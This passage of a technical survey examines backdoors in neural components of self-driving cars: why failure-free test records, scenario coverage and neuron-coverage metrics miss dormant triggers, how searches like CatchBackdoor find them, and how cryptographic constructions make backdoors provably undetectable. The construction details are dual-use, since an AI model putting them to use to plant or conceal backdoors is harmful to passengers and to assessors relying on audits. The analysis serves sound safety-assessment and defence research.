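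The least favourable prior for this theorem gives probability 1 − φ to a car that fails as rarely as technology allows in the first city and slightly too often in the second. A car with a backdoor whose trigger appears only in the second city would fit that description. Because such a car fails so rarely in the first city, each safe mile there makes it more likely relative to the alternatives. Beyond a certain point, more safe driving in the first city increases the number of miles the assessor needs in the second. Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case.

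The proposed remedy is to drive in the second city. That makes sense for weather or road layout, since the testers will meet the same conditions as later passengers. With a backdoor, the relevant condition is the attacker's trigger, and nobody can collect miles with the trigger present if the attacker withholds it until the tests are over.

Long runs of success can also mislead when demands are not independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, compared confidence figures that assume independence with conservative figures that allow for some doubt about it. The two are close at first, but as passes accumulate, the first approaches certainty while the second can eventually fall. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they found that in some cases a record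 with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with some. A very long run of successes may mean only that conditions stayed favourable throughout, just as a backdoored component keeps passing while its trigger is absent.

A date trigger is the simplest example of how this defeats bootstrapping. Suppose again that P = 0.9, but that the remaining 10% is entirely the probability of a backdoor that activates in the second year. A backdoored fleet and a clean one are equally likely to have a safe first year, so a safe first year leaves the odds unchanged. The true chance of a safe second year is 90%, but the worst-case formula gives 97%. If the backdoor instead activates in the eleventh year, then after ten safe years with a fleet of constant size, the formula gives 99.6% for the next year, while the true chance is still 90%.

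The same thing happens if an attacker has an ordinary sticker and waits. The company takes each quiet month as a reason to put more cars on the road, so waiting also gives the attacker a larger target.

### Failures recorded without their kind

The discussion so far has assumed a test record with no failures, but learned components do fail, and companies do not always record how. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The monitor can intervene unnecessarily (a false positive) or fail to intervene when it should (a false negative). They asked what happens when an assessor applies conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to a log that gives only the total number of failures.

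Whether an assessor can tell the two kinds of failure apart matters only once a failure occurs. Salako and Muhammad considered a monitor that had made about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in some bound, before failing once. An assessor who knew only that it had failed once could regain the lost confidence after roughly 10 billion further correct decisions. An assessor who also knew the kind of failure, and could argue that neither kind was rarer than a certain minimum, needed about 10 trillion. Without that argument, the second assessor could never regain the confidence.

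Knowing more makes the assessor much more cautious here because a good monitor might make almost all its rare errors in one direction. An error in the other direction is then strong evidence that the monitor isn't a good one, but a bare count of errors doesn't include their direction. CBI guarantees the most pessimistic conclusion only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor supplies, so an assessor who applies it carefully to a coarse log can still be too optimistic.

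Logs from a sign recogniser have a similar gap if they do not separate ordinary errors from triggered ones. One more misread sign among thousands hardly changes an estimated error rate, but a single error traced to a trigger would show that there is a backdoor. Salako and Muhammad handle missing detail by calculating the confidence for every possible division of the failures into kinds and reporting the lowest. This would be very harsh if applied to backdoors, because as long as any error is unexplained, it could have been triggered, and confidence that no backdoor exists would be zero. It is more practical to keep the inputs and the software version with each failure so that engineers can investigate it later.

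### Where r could come from

For ordinary faults, assessors can look at a supplier's earlier products. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* bases that probability on experience with similar systems. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest also using the share of faults that a verification method has caught in the past. They admit that both sources are uncertain, because a product that has worked for years may still contain an undiscovered fault.

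This uncertainty is much worse for backdoors because no reliable base rate exists. If a supplier has delivered 50 models and nobody has found a backdoor in any of them, there might have been none, or no trigger might ever have appeared. The rate may also vary, since a recogniser that goes into a million cars is a more attractive target than one in a laboratory.

The assessor can still ask experts for their judgement. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal elicitation, in which experts might say how surprised they would be by various outcomes. They note that its purpose is to make the judgement transparent and repeatable, since there may be no objectively correct prior. If several values are defensible, they advise checking whether the conclusion depends on which one is chosen. It does in the worked example, where the target is a failure probability of 10^-9 per demand. An r of 1 in 100 gives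 10^-6, which misses the target, and an r of 1 in a million gives 10^-10, which meets it.

The assumption that the attacker presents the trigger in 1 in 10,000 demands is just as hard to defend. Someone who applied CBI strictly and knew nothing about the attacker's opportunities would have to assume that every demand might carry the trigger. The failure probability would then be r. Evidence about who trained the model, and on what data, could lower r, and limits on access to the sensor could lower the trigger rate.

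### Stating the condition

One response is to leave r out of the statistical claim and state the condition openly, as in "if nobody has planted a backdoor, there is 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p". Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems for Britain's defence laboratory, take a compatible approach. They keep the uncertainty that comes from a statistical method separate from the doubt that an assumption might be wrong. They call reasons for the second kind of doubt "defeaters", and anyone making the argument has to answer each one or accept lower confidence. They say that combining the two kinds of doubt into one number is still a research problem, and that in many situations the judgement will be qualitative.

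British nuclear regulation already divides the evidence in a similar way. According to Bishop and colleagues, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects one part of a safety argument to show that the production process was excellent and another to provide independent confidence, including through statistical tests. Western civil aviation regulators do not require a probability for design faults and rely on evidence of good practice. In either system, evidence against tampering could go with the evidence about how the developers built the software.

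A conditional claim alone does not tell a buyer whether the component is safe enough to install in a car, and a hurried reader may remember the 95% and forget the condition. A single combined figure is worse because its precision makes it easy to miss that it depends on a guess about r. It would be better to give the conditional claim together with the failure probability for a range of values of r. In the example, the buyer would then see that the component meets its target only if the chance of a backdoor is below 1 in 100,000, and could ask the supplier for evidence of that.

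## Scenario coverage and neuron coverage

Random testing selects conditions by chance, so it rarely includes a backdoor's trigger. Testers can instead list the conditions that matter and test each one. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, report that the self-driving industry largely favours this approach, known as scenario-based testing, because driving enough miles would cost too much and put people at risk. Testers measure their progress by coverage, the share of listed conditions they have tested. A rare condition counts as much as a common one, so coverage looks like a promising way to expose a dormant backdoor.

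### How a catalogue divides the road

A catalogue of scenarios starts from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Zhao and colleagues describe four levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "the car approaches a stop sign in the rain". An abstract scenario puts that sentence in machine-readable form. A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, such as a distance of 5 to 100 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as 40 metres, 15 degrees off centre and light rain, and is the only kind a tester can run.

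Distance and angle are continuous, so testers divide their ranges into bands. They count a combination as covered when they have run at least one concrete scenario from it. Six kinds of weather, ten distance bands and nine viewing-angle bands make 540 combinations, and a tester who runs one scenario from each can report 100% coverage.

The stop sign has no sticker on it in any of the 540 tests, because the list of attributes doesn't include stickers. Coverage is a percentage of what is on the list, so a missing attribute cannot lower it. A stop sign with a yellow square on it, 40 metres away in light rain, belongs to a combination already marked as covered.

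The tester could add stickers to the list. Ten colours, ten shapes, five sizes and twenty positions make 10,000 possible stickers, which raises the total from 540 scenarios to 5.4 million. That still leaves out objects beside the sign and pairs of stickers. Each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of scenarios, so forty of them would turn the original 540 into about 600 trillion.

A common way to reduce the number of tests is to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, explain that nearly all failures in conventional software seem to come from interactions between a few parameters. With four attributes of ten values each, 100 well-chosen tests can cover every pair, while covering every full combination would take 10,000. Pairwise testing works well for accidental faults. But if an attacker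 ties the trigger to one combination of all four values, without knowing which tests will run, there is a 99% chance that the 100 tests miss it.

Scenario tests usually run in a simulator, which builds each scene from a library of digital objects and textures. If the library contains only clean stop signs, the chance q that a test includes the yellow square is zero, and running more tests will not reveal the backdoor. Even if someone adds the sticker, the simulated yellow may differ from what a real camera records and so may not trigger the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues note that engineers still lack rigorous methods for measuring how faithful a simulation is and for converting that into a level of risk.

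### What full coverage leaves unknown

Suppose that the car passes every scenario in the catalogue. To say how often it will fail in use, an assessor needs what Zhao and colleagues call the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario:

pfs = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is a concrete scenario, I(x) is 1 if the car fails in it and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the operational profile. Coverage does not depend on Op(x), so a test from a combination that makes up a fifth of all driving raises coverage by as much as a test from one that occurs once a decade. Even at 100% coverage, the assessor therefore cannot know the remaining risk without also knowing how often scenarios occur, both within each combination and across combinations.

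Full coverage is also a somewhat arbitrary stopping point, because a tester who divides distance into five bands instead of ten reaches it with half as many tests.

Zhao and colleagues also question whether hunting for unusual failures makes cars much safer. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these may help less than fixing a few faults that appear every five years. Their models also suggest that neither scenario testing nor mileage testing is always the better choice. The advice about which faults to fix is sound for accidental faults, but a backdoor with a rare trigger looks like a 5,000-year bug until the attacker uses it, so a team that ranks faults by how often they would occur by chance would put it near the bottom.

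### Searching for rare failures

Testers can let a program search for failures instead of working through a grid. The program needs a score for how close each test came to failing, such as the smallest gap between the car and the vehicle ahead. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of scenarios, keeps those with the smallest gaps and draws the next batch from similar ones. Importance sampling runs dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in traffic, then weights the results to correct for this. Salako and Muhammad note that both methods expose a car to rare, dangerous scenarios sooner, but that such approaches typically need complete priors, detailed data or validated simulation models.

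These searches rely on near-misses. A car that hits a pedestrian at 50 kilometres per hour probably stops just in time at 45, and that near-miss directs the search towards higher speeds. For a sign recogniser, the score could be the network's confidence when it identifies a stop sign, which falls gradually as fog thickens. A tester who has the network's weights can also calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would alter that confidence.

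A sharp trigger may not provide any such guidance. For example, a trigger might consist of twenty yes-or-no features. If each correct feature lowers the network's confidence a little, the tester can try the features one at a time and find the whole trigger in about 20 tests. If the confidence changes only when all twenty are correct, the tester has to guess among about a million combinations and will need about half a million tests on average. Importance sampling can make matters worse. If the program never samples the trigger, weighting the samples cannot correct for the omission, and the estimated failure rate may look precise while leaving out the backdoor.

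Real triggers are not always this exact. For example, Wen and colleagues built length triggers, and lengths close to the chosen one sometimes activated the backdoor too.

### Counting neurons instead of scenarios

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's internal structure the tests have exercised, so it does not depend on anyone's list of road conditions. In conventional software, it can expose a planted fault. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is the number 0xdeadbeef. A random 32-bit input has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the fault. But the faulty behaviour has its own branch in the code, and a coverage tool shows that no test has run that branch. A reviewer can then read the branch and see what activates it.

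A neural network has no such branch, because the same code runs on every input. For most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code. They therefore proposed counting the neurons that a test activates. A neuron is a small unit that adds up weighted values from the previous layer and outputs the result, often after replacing negative numbers with zero. This output is its activation. The same random input that ran all the code activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

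Other researchers have since proposed finer measures. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, define the main ones as follows:

- **Neuron coverage** is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold in at least one test.
- **k-multisection coverage** divides the range of activations that each neuron showed on the training data into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.
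- **Neuron boundary coverage** counts how many neurons go above or below that range. Strong activation coverage counts only those that go above it.
- **Top-k coverage** counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer in at least one test.
- **MC/DC**, or modified condition/decision coverage, comes from aviation software, where tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In the network version, a neuron in one layer is the condition and a neuron in the next layer is the decision. A pair of tests must change both while the other neurons in the first layer stay the same. There are four variants, depending on whether a "change" means a change of sign or of value in each layer.

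### A network with full coverage and an untested trigger

A very small network shows how a trigger can escape these measures. Suppose three neurons detect a red octagon (R), a yellow patch (Y) and a square mark (Q), each with an activation of 1 if its feature is present and 0 if not. Two output neurons calculate a stop score of 1.5 × R and a speed-limit score of Y + Q, and the network classifies the sign by the higher score. The example leaves out the neurons that would recognise real speed-limit signs.

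| Image | R | Y | Q | Stop score | Speed-limit score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | Stop |
| Stop sign with a yellow leaf | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | Stop |
| Stop sign with a white square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Stop |
| Stop sign with a yellow square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Speed limit |

If the test set contains only the first three images, each of the five neurons is active at least once, so neuron coverage is 100%. The network makes no errors on these images, but the test set does not include the trigger in the last row.

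MC/DC does not help either. The tester adds a picture of an empty road, which makes all the activations zero. Comparing the clean sign with each of the other three test images then shows that Y and Q can each change the speed-limit score alone and that R can change the stop score, which covers every connection in the network.

Testing the yellow square would raise boundary coverage, because the square produces a speed-limit score of 2 and the other images never exceed 1. But an uncovered boundary would not prompt anyone to look for the trigger, because normal testing leaves nearly all boundaries uncovered. Boundary coverage was below 6% on the five networks for which Usman and colleagues measured ordinary test sets.

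Sekhon and Fleming proposed a criterion that would reveal that Y and Q have never been active together. It requires tests to try every on-off combination of each pair of neurons in a layer, together with the neuron they feed. An attacker could respond with a trigger that needs three features. The criterion is also much harder to satisfy than neuron coverage. On three small digit recognisers, 550 generated tests reached 98.5% neuron coverage on average but only 31% coverage of these combinations. With two thirds of the combinations untested, the one that forms a trigger would be hard to identify.

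Checking pairs also takes a lot of computation in large networks. According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), the computation for the sign-sign variant of MC/DC grows with the square of both the number of tests and the number of neurons. For 10,000 tests and a million neurons, that is on the order of 10^20 steps. The study does not use this criterion in its evaluation.

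### An experiment with a poisoned model

Usman and colleagues tested whether these measures respond to a real backdoor. They put a white square in the bottom right corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that a small image classifier would read any digit with the square as a 7. The network classified 98.63% of clean test images correctly, but only 10.38% of test images with the square. About a tenth of the digits are sevens, so the backdoor must have worked almost every time.

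The researchers then made seven test sets of 1,000 images each, in which 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 10% of the images had the white square. If a coverage measure can indicate how well a test set exposes a backdoor, it should rise with the share of triggered images. They tried fourteen versions of the measures and averaged the results over five runs:

| Measure | Effect of more triggered images |
|---|---|
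| k-multisection, 10 and 1,000 sections | Rose |
| Neuron boundary and strong activation | Rose |
| Top-k, setting 1,000 | Rose |
| Top-k, setting 10 | Fell |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | Stayed at 100% |
| Neuron coverage, thresholds 0.2 and 0.75 | Almost no change |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | Fell slightly |
| MC/DC, sign-sign | Stayed at 0% |
| MC/DC, value-value | Stayed at 100% |
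| MC/DC, sign-value and value-sign | Fell slightly |

Only five of the fourteen coverage measures rose when the researchers replaced clean images with triggered ones, while ten rose when they used adversarial examples instead. Accuracy was a clearer signal than many of these measures, falling from 98.52% to 89.60% as the share of triggered images rose from 0 to 10%. A tester with those images and their correct labels would have noticed the backdoor without measuring coverage.

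The boundary measures gave the most useful result. In the clean test set, no more than about one image in 1,000 crossed any single boundary. When 100 of the images had the trigger, about 65 images crossed the same boundary, presumably because some neuron responded to the white square. A tester who looked at those counts, and not just at the percentage covered, would have had good reason to investigate. However, the boundaries come from the training data, so if a dishonest supplier leaves triggered images in the data it provides, the unusual activations become part of the normal range.

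This result comes from one small network with a conspicuous trigger, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that testers cannot assume a test set with higher coverage is more likely to contain the trigger.

### Coverage and the failures it misses

Some coverage measures reach their maximum long before testing has found all the failures. Usman and colleagues found that a tenth of the standard test set brought neuron coverage and top-k coverage to their highest values on one digit recogniser. Sekhon and Fleming reached 100% neuron coverage on another with two images, then found many more failures.

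Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold the tester sets. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that the same 54-layer network, tested on the same images, had 99.95% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.3 and 20.36% at 0.9.

Studies have mostly found that coverage is only weakly linked to other signs of quality. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examined 100 models and found that raising coverage did not make them more robust against adversarial examples. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compared models retrained on test images that increased coverage with models retrained on images that did not, and found no significant difference in quality.

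A larger test set usually covers more of a network, which weakens earlier evidence for coverage that came from adding adversarial images to a test set and seeing coverage rise. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) started with 5,000 ordinary images that covered 58.53% of the sections in one network. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary ones raised it to 64.50%. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, with test sets of equal size, structural coverage generally lacked even a moderate positive correlation with the share of inputs that revealed errors. Measures of how far a network's internal activity departs from its activity on the training data did better, and one had at least a moderate correlation in more than half of the cases.

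A newer criterion, NLC, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the activations in each layer vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can therefore lower coverage. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did. NLC's inventors suggested ignoring any test that lowers the figure, but the result then varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

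Except for the white-square experiment, these studies covered ordinary errors and adversarial examples. A measure weakly related to failures in general could still be good at finding backdoors, but someone would have to show that it is.

### What a coverage figure can support

Low coverage is often more informative than high coverage. Usman and colleagues used simulated images to measure coverage of a network that tracks the centre line of a runway. With each neuron's range divided into ten sections, the images reached 62% of the sections, compared with at least 85% for the other networks. The lower figure was a useful warning that the tests might have left some of the network's behaviour unexamined.

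High coverage shows only that the testers ran the conditions on their list or activated the neurons they counted. If the component also gave correct answers, they can say it handled those tests.

One advantage of a scenario catalogue over driven miles is that an outside reviewer can read it. A reviewer who notices that the stop signs are always clean can ask for tests with stickers. A safety case should therefore include the full catalogue, because a coverage figure of 100% doesn't show which scenarios are missing.

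### When a search does find the trigger

Tests that track a network's internal activity can still find backdoors. Pei and colleagues' program changes images both to activate more neurons and to make several networks for the same task disagree. It found, for example, that one steering network turned towards a guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. Since the permitted changes include covering part of an image, such a search might by chance find a sticker that works as a trigger, if the other networks do not share the backdoor.

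*CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) searches specifically for backdoors using fuzzing, which means repeatedly altering inputs and checking for unusual behaviour. For each input, the program identifies a "neural path", the neurons in each layer that most influence the prediction. Triggered images tend to share a path, while clean images from different classes have different ones. The program starts from clean images, or even random noise, and repeatedly strengthens the influential neurons until the paths converge. It then works backwards to a candidate trigger, adds it to a few hundred images, and reports a backdoor if more than half of them receive the same label.

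Jin and colleagues tested this method on seven image classifiers and eleven kinds of attack, and reported that it detected all the backdoored models in their main comparison. For the *BadNets* attack on one network, the candidate trigger sent 93.6% of images to the same label. For an attack designed to evade detection, the figure was between 54.8% and 61.4%, not far above the 50% limit. The method also worked on triggers that covered about half of the image, where two earlier scanners failed. It was less effective on deeper networks and against some attacks that leave the training labels correct. It requires access to the weights and assumes a single trigger with a single target label.

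The search succeeds because an image with only part of the trigger already shifts the path towards the backdoor. Similarly, in the small network above, a yellow leaf doesn't change the answer but raises the speed-limit score from 0 to 1, which a program monitoring the scores would detect.

An attacker could remove this hint by adding a neuron that stays at zero until yellow and square appear together. But no clean test would activate that neuron, so neuron coverage would fall below 100%. The inactive neuron would be easy to notice in a network this small, but in a large one it might be one of many. Nearly four fifths of the neurons in Li and colleagues' 54-layer network never exceeded the 0.9 threshold.

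## Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Programs such as CatchBackdoor rely on traces that attackers can learn to remove, forcing defenders to look for new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether an attacker could end this cycle by planting a backdoor that no efficient test can find, including tests not yet invented. Proving this requires an exact definition of "undetectable", and they took theirs from cryptography.

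### The definitions

They consider a classifier that answers either +1 or −1, and three algorithms:

- Train is the honest training algorithm. It draws examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier h.
- Backdoor is the attacker's replacement for Train. It draws examples from the same distribution and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key, bk, which the attacker keeps.
- Activate takes an input x and the key. It returns a new input x′, within a fixed distance of x, that gets the opposite answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

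Unlike the stop-sign sticker in *BadNets*, a backdoor key lets its holder turn any input into a triggered one.

An auditor now receives a classifier without knowing which algorithm produced it, and runs some program A that outputs 1 if it judges the classifier to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every efficient A, the difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

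is negligible. "Efficient" means that A's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means that as n grows, the difference eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse power of n. Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the auditor can see. In black-box undetectability, the auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs. In white-box undetectability, the auditor receives a complete description of the classifier, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version in which the auditor sees only averages over the data, such as the error rate, like the buyer in *BadNets* who checks a single accuracy score.

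An undetectable backdoor must leave accuracy almost unchanged, because otherwise an auditor could detect it by measuring accuracy. Triggered inputs must also be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. The *BadNets* networks do not meet this standard, because they were noticeably less accurate on clean speed-limit signs. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that attacks that only poison the training data generally fail to meet it too.

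The definition also depends on the choice of Train, because a backdoored network might be indistinguishable from networks trained with one method but easy to tell from those trained with another.

Non-replicability is a separate property that concerns whether people who observe the attack can reproduce it. The definition compares two outsiders who both have the backdoored model, one of whom can also ask the attacker for triggered versions of as many inputs as they like. The backdoor is non-replicable if this access makes that outsider at most negligibly better than the other at producing a new pair of nearby inputs to which the model gives different answers. The comparison is needed because the model may also have ordinary adversarial examples, which either outsider could find.

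### A backdoor made from a digital signature

The simplest keyed backdoor is a password. The attacker adds a check to the network so that anyone whose input contains a secret pattern can control its output. Random tests would practically never contain a long pattern, but anyone with the weights could read the pattern from them, and someone who collected enough triggered inputs could work it out.

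A digital signature removes this weakness. Its owner has a secret signing key, which produces a signature on any message, and a public verification key, which lets anyone check that the signature is valid. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages of their choice.

Goldwasser and colleagues use this to backdoor any finished classifier h. The attacker treats each input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a space σ that could hold a signature. Next to the classifier, the attacker adds a component that contains the public verification key and checks whether σ is a valid signature on w and y. The combined model then works as follows:

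h̃(w, y, σ) = the answer encoded by y, if σ is a valid signature on (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

The backdoor key is the signing key. To trigger the backdoor, the key's holder sets y and writes the matching signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, where n is the signature length in bits.

Black-box undetectability follows from the security of the signature scheme. The models h and h̃ can disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester without the signing key would have to forge a signature to find such an input, and a secure scheme makes this practically impossible for any efficient tester. Every answer the tester receives is therefore the one the honest model would have given. The result holds for every training algorithm and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much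 of cryptography already relies on their existence. Non-replicability follows similarly, because a new triggered input would contain a new forged signature.

Having the weights does not make the trigger easier to find, because they contain only the verification key. But a reviewer who reads them may well notice a signature check, which a sign recogniser has no reason to contain. The reviewer would then have strong reason to suspect a backdoor but still could not produce a single misread sign. Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a version of the check that fits into a four-layer network and looks more like the result of ordinary training, but they could not prove that it would escape a white-box audit.

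Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built this kind of backdoor for image classifiers. Their system extracts a hidden message and signature from the image and passes them to a verifier that runs beside the network. If the signature is valid, the verifier's output replaces the network's. The network does not change, so its accuracy on clean images stays the same. In this form the backdoor is ordinary software wrapped around a network, and a code review should find it. Ngo and colleagues also use the mechanism for benign purposes, such as proving who owns a model or tracing a leaked copy.

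Further training may not remove a signature backdoor. When an input carries no valid signature, the verifier has no effect on the output, so in most natural versions gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not change the verifier's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a more general result. An attacker can rebuild any network as three copies and output their majority answer, so that a small change to one weight never alters the output and gradient descent leaves the whole network unchanged. A buyer would probably notice this, since fine-tuning the model would have no effect.

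### Tests that only query the model

Counting failure-free runs, logging miles driven and working through scenario catalogues all test a component by giving it inputs and judging its outputs, so the signature theorem applies to all three.

Suppose an honest model passes some test with probability 0.9, and the backdoored model's probability of passing differs by at most 2^-100. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of a backdoor by the ratio of the two probabilities, so a pass lowers the odds by less than one part in 10^30. An assessor who gave the backdoor a 1 in 1,000 chance before the test must give it practically the same chance afterwards.

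The earlier calculations reached a similar result by assuming a rare trigger and random tests. The theorem also covers tests that search for the trigger by choosing each input based on previous answers. A signature with one wrong bit is as invalid as a random string, so the answers don't show whether the search is getting closer.

The theorem covers only what a tester can learn from outputs, and its definition of undetectability leaves out timing. Checking a signature takes computing time, so a tester who timed the answers might find evidence of the backdoor.

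The attacker must also be able to write an exact string of bits into the input. That is easy in an online loan application and much harder with a sticker that a moving car photographs in changing light. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would let the trigger survive some disturbance, but they do not test such a trigger with a camera. In a vehicle, the signature backdoor is most plausible where the attacker can alter the image data after the camera captures it.

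### Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers

To survive a white-box audit, the attacker needs weights that look exactly like honest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for a method called random Fourier features, which trains a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, found by multiplying matching coordinates of gᵢ and x and adding the results. The computer draws each vector gᵢ from a normal distribution and each bᵢ at random between 0 and 1. These values then stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ.

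The attacker follows this procedure faithfully, on the customer's own data, and tampers only with the random draw of the vectors gᵢ. They first pick a secret vector bk. They then draw each gᵢ from a distribution in which ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is almost always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding bk to an input therefore shifts the angle inside each cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign:

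cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + bk⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the total does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The proof requires that the original total not be too close to zero. The network contains no component that checks for a trigger, so a reviewer has no suspicious part to find.

The tampered vectors gather in thin parallel layers along the direction of bk, which is why researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In every other direction they look normal. Anyone who knew the secret direction would see the layers immediately, but an auditor has to find it in a space with very many dimensions.

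Deciding whether such layers exist is a version of the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem. Cryptographers have proved that an efficient solution to CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on finding such vectors being hard.

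The proof of undetectability shows that an auditor who could detect the backdoor could also be used to solve CLWE. Suppose somebody wants to know whether a batch of vectors is honest or layered. They can train the output weights on top of the vectors and give the finished network to the auditor, whose verdict answers the question. If CLWE is hard, no such auditor exists, even one who also has the training data. For the same reason, a customer who demands proof that the supplier ran the right algorithm on the right data is still exposed if the supplier chose the random numbers.

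Unlike the signature version, this backdoor exposes its key to anyone who obtains one triggered input and its original. Since x′ = x + bk, subtracting the original from the triggered input recovers the key. An operator who keeps detailed records of inputs might therefore need to catch only one attack to prove that the backdoor exists.

The second white-box construction concerns a one-layer network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The network averages the units' outputs and compares the average with a threshold. The attacker draws the random weights with slightly more variance along a secret direction that has only a few non-zero coordinates. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the average above the threshold. As described, the backdoor can only turn negative answers into positive ones. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof.

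Detecting the extra variance is a problem called Sparse PCA. Its presumed difficulty rests on the planted clique conjecture, which researchers widely believe. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network when the group is small enough.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the Fourier construction with two ordinary numerical Python libraries and no specialised cryptographic software. They compared the weights and outputs of backdoored and clean models, varied the share of coordinates that the key affects, and found no evidence of a detectable difference.

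That is useful evidence about how easy the backdoor is to build, but weaker evidence about how hard it is to detect. General statistical tests could miss a hidden direction that a specialised lattice algorithm would find, and Collins and colleagues did not try to reproduce the argument that links detection to lattice problems. Their results also come, by default, from a program that only approximates the distribution in the theorem, though they also wrote an exact version.

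### Whether the key is worth having

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the backdoor in the Fourier construction gives its owner little, even though it is undetectable. They report that an efficient outsider can do more than the key holder, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out.

A rough calculation suggests how that can happen. If an outsider moves an input a distance of 1 in a random direction, each ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and a change of 1 takes the cosine through a full turn. The hidden units' new values are almost unrelated to their old ones, so the answer should flip about half the time, and a few attempts will usually be enough. The key moves the input farther than 1. If it changes s coordinates, the theorem gives it a length of 2√s, which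 is 20 when s is 100.

Goldwasser and colleagues had argued the opposite, that their backdoor needs much smaller changes than natural adversarial examples do. They compared it with a general result that a typical input with d coordinates lies within about √d of the boundary between the two answers. But that is an upper limit for all classifiers, and a particular classifier may be far easier to fool.

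An attacker can fool a backdoored network without the key, and can fool an honest network too. This reduces the practical harm of the backdoor, although the key works reliably on the first attempt. The proof of undetectability still holds, because an auditor cannot tell a backdoored network from an honest one.

### Obfuscated networks

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can be, for any training method, if the supplier obfuscates the finished network.

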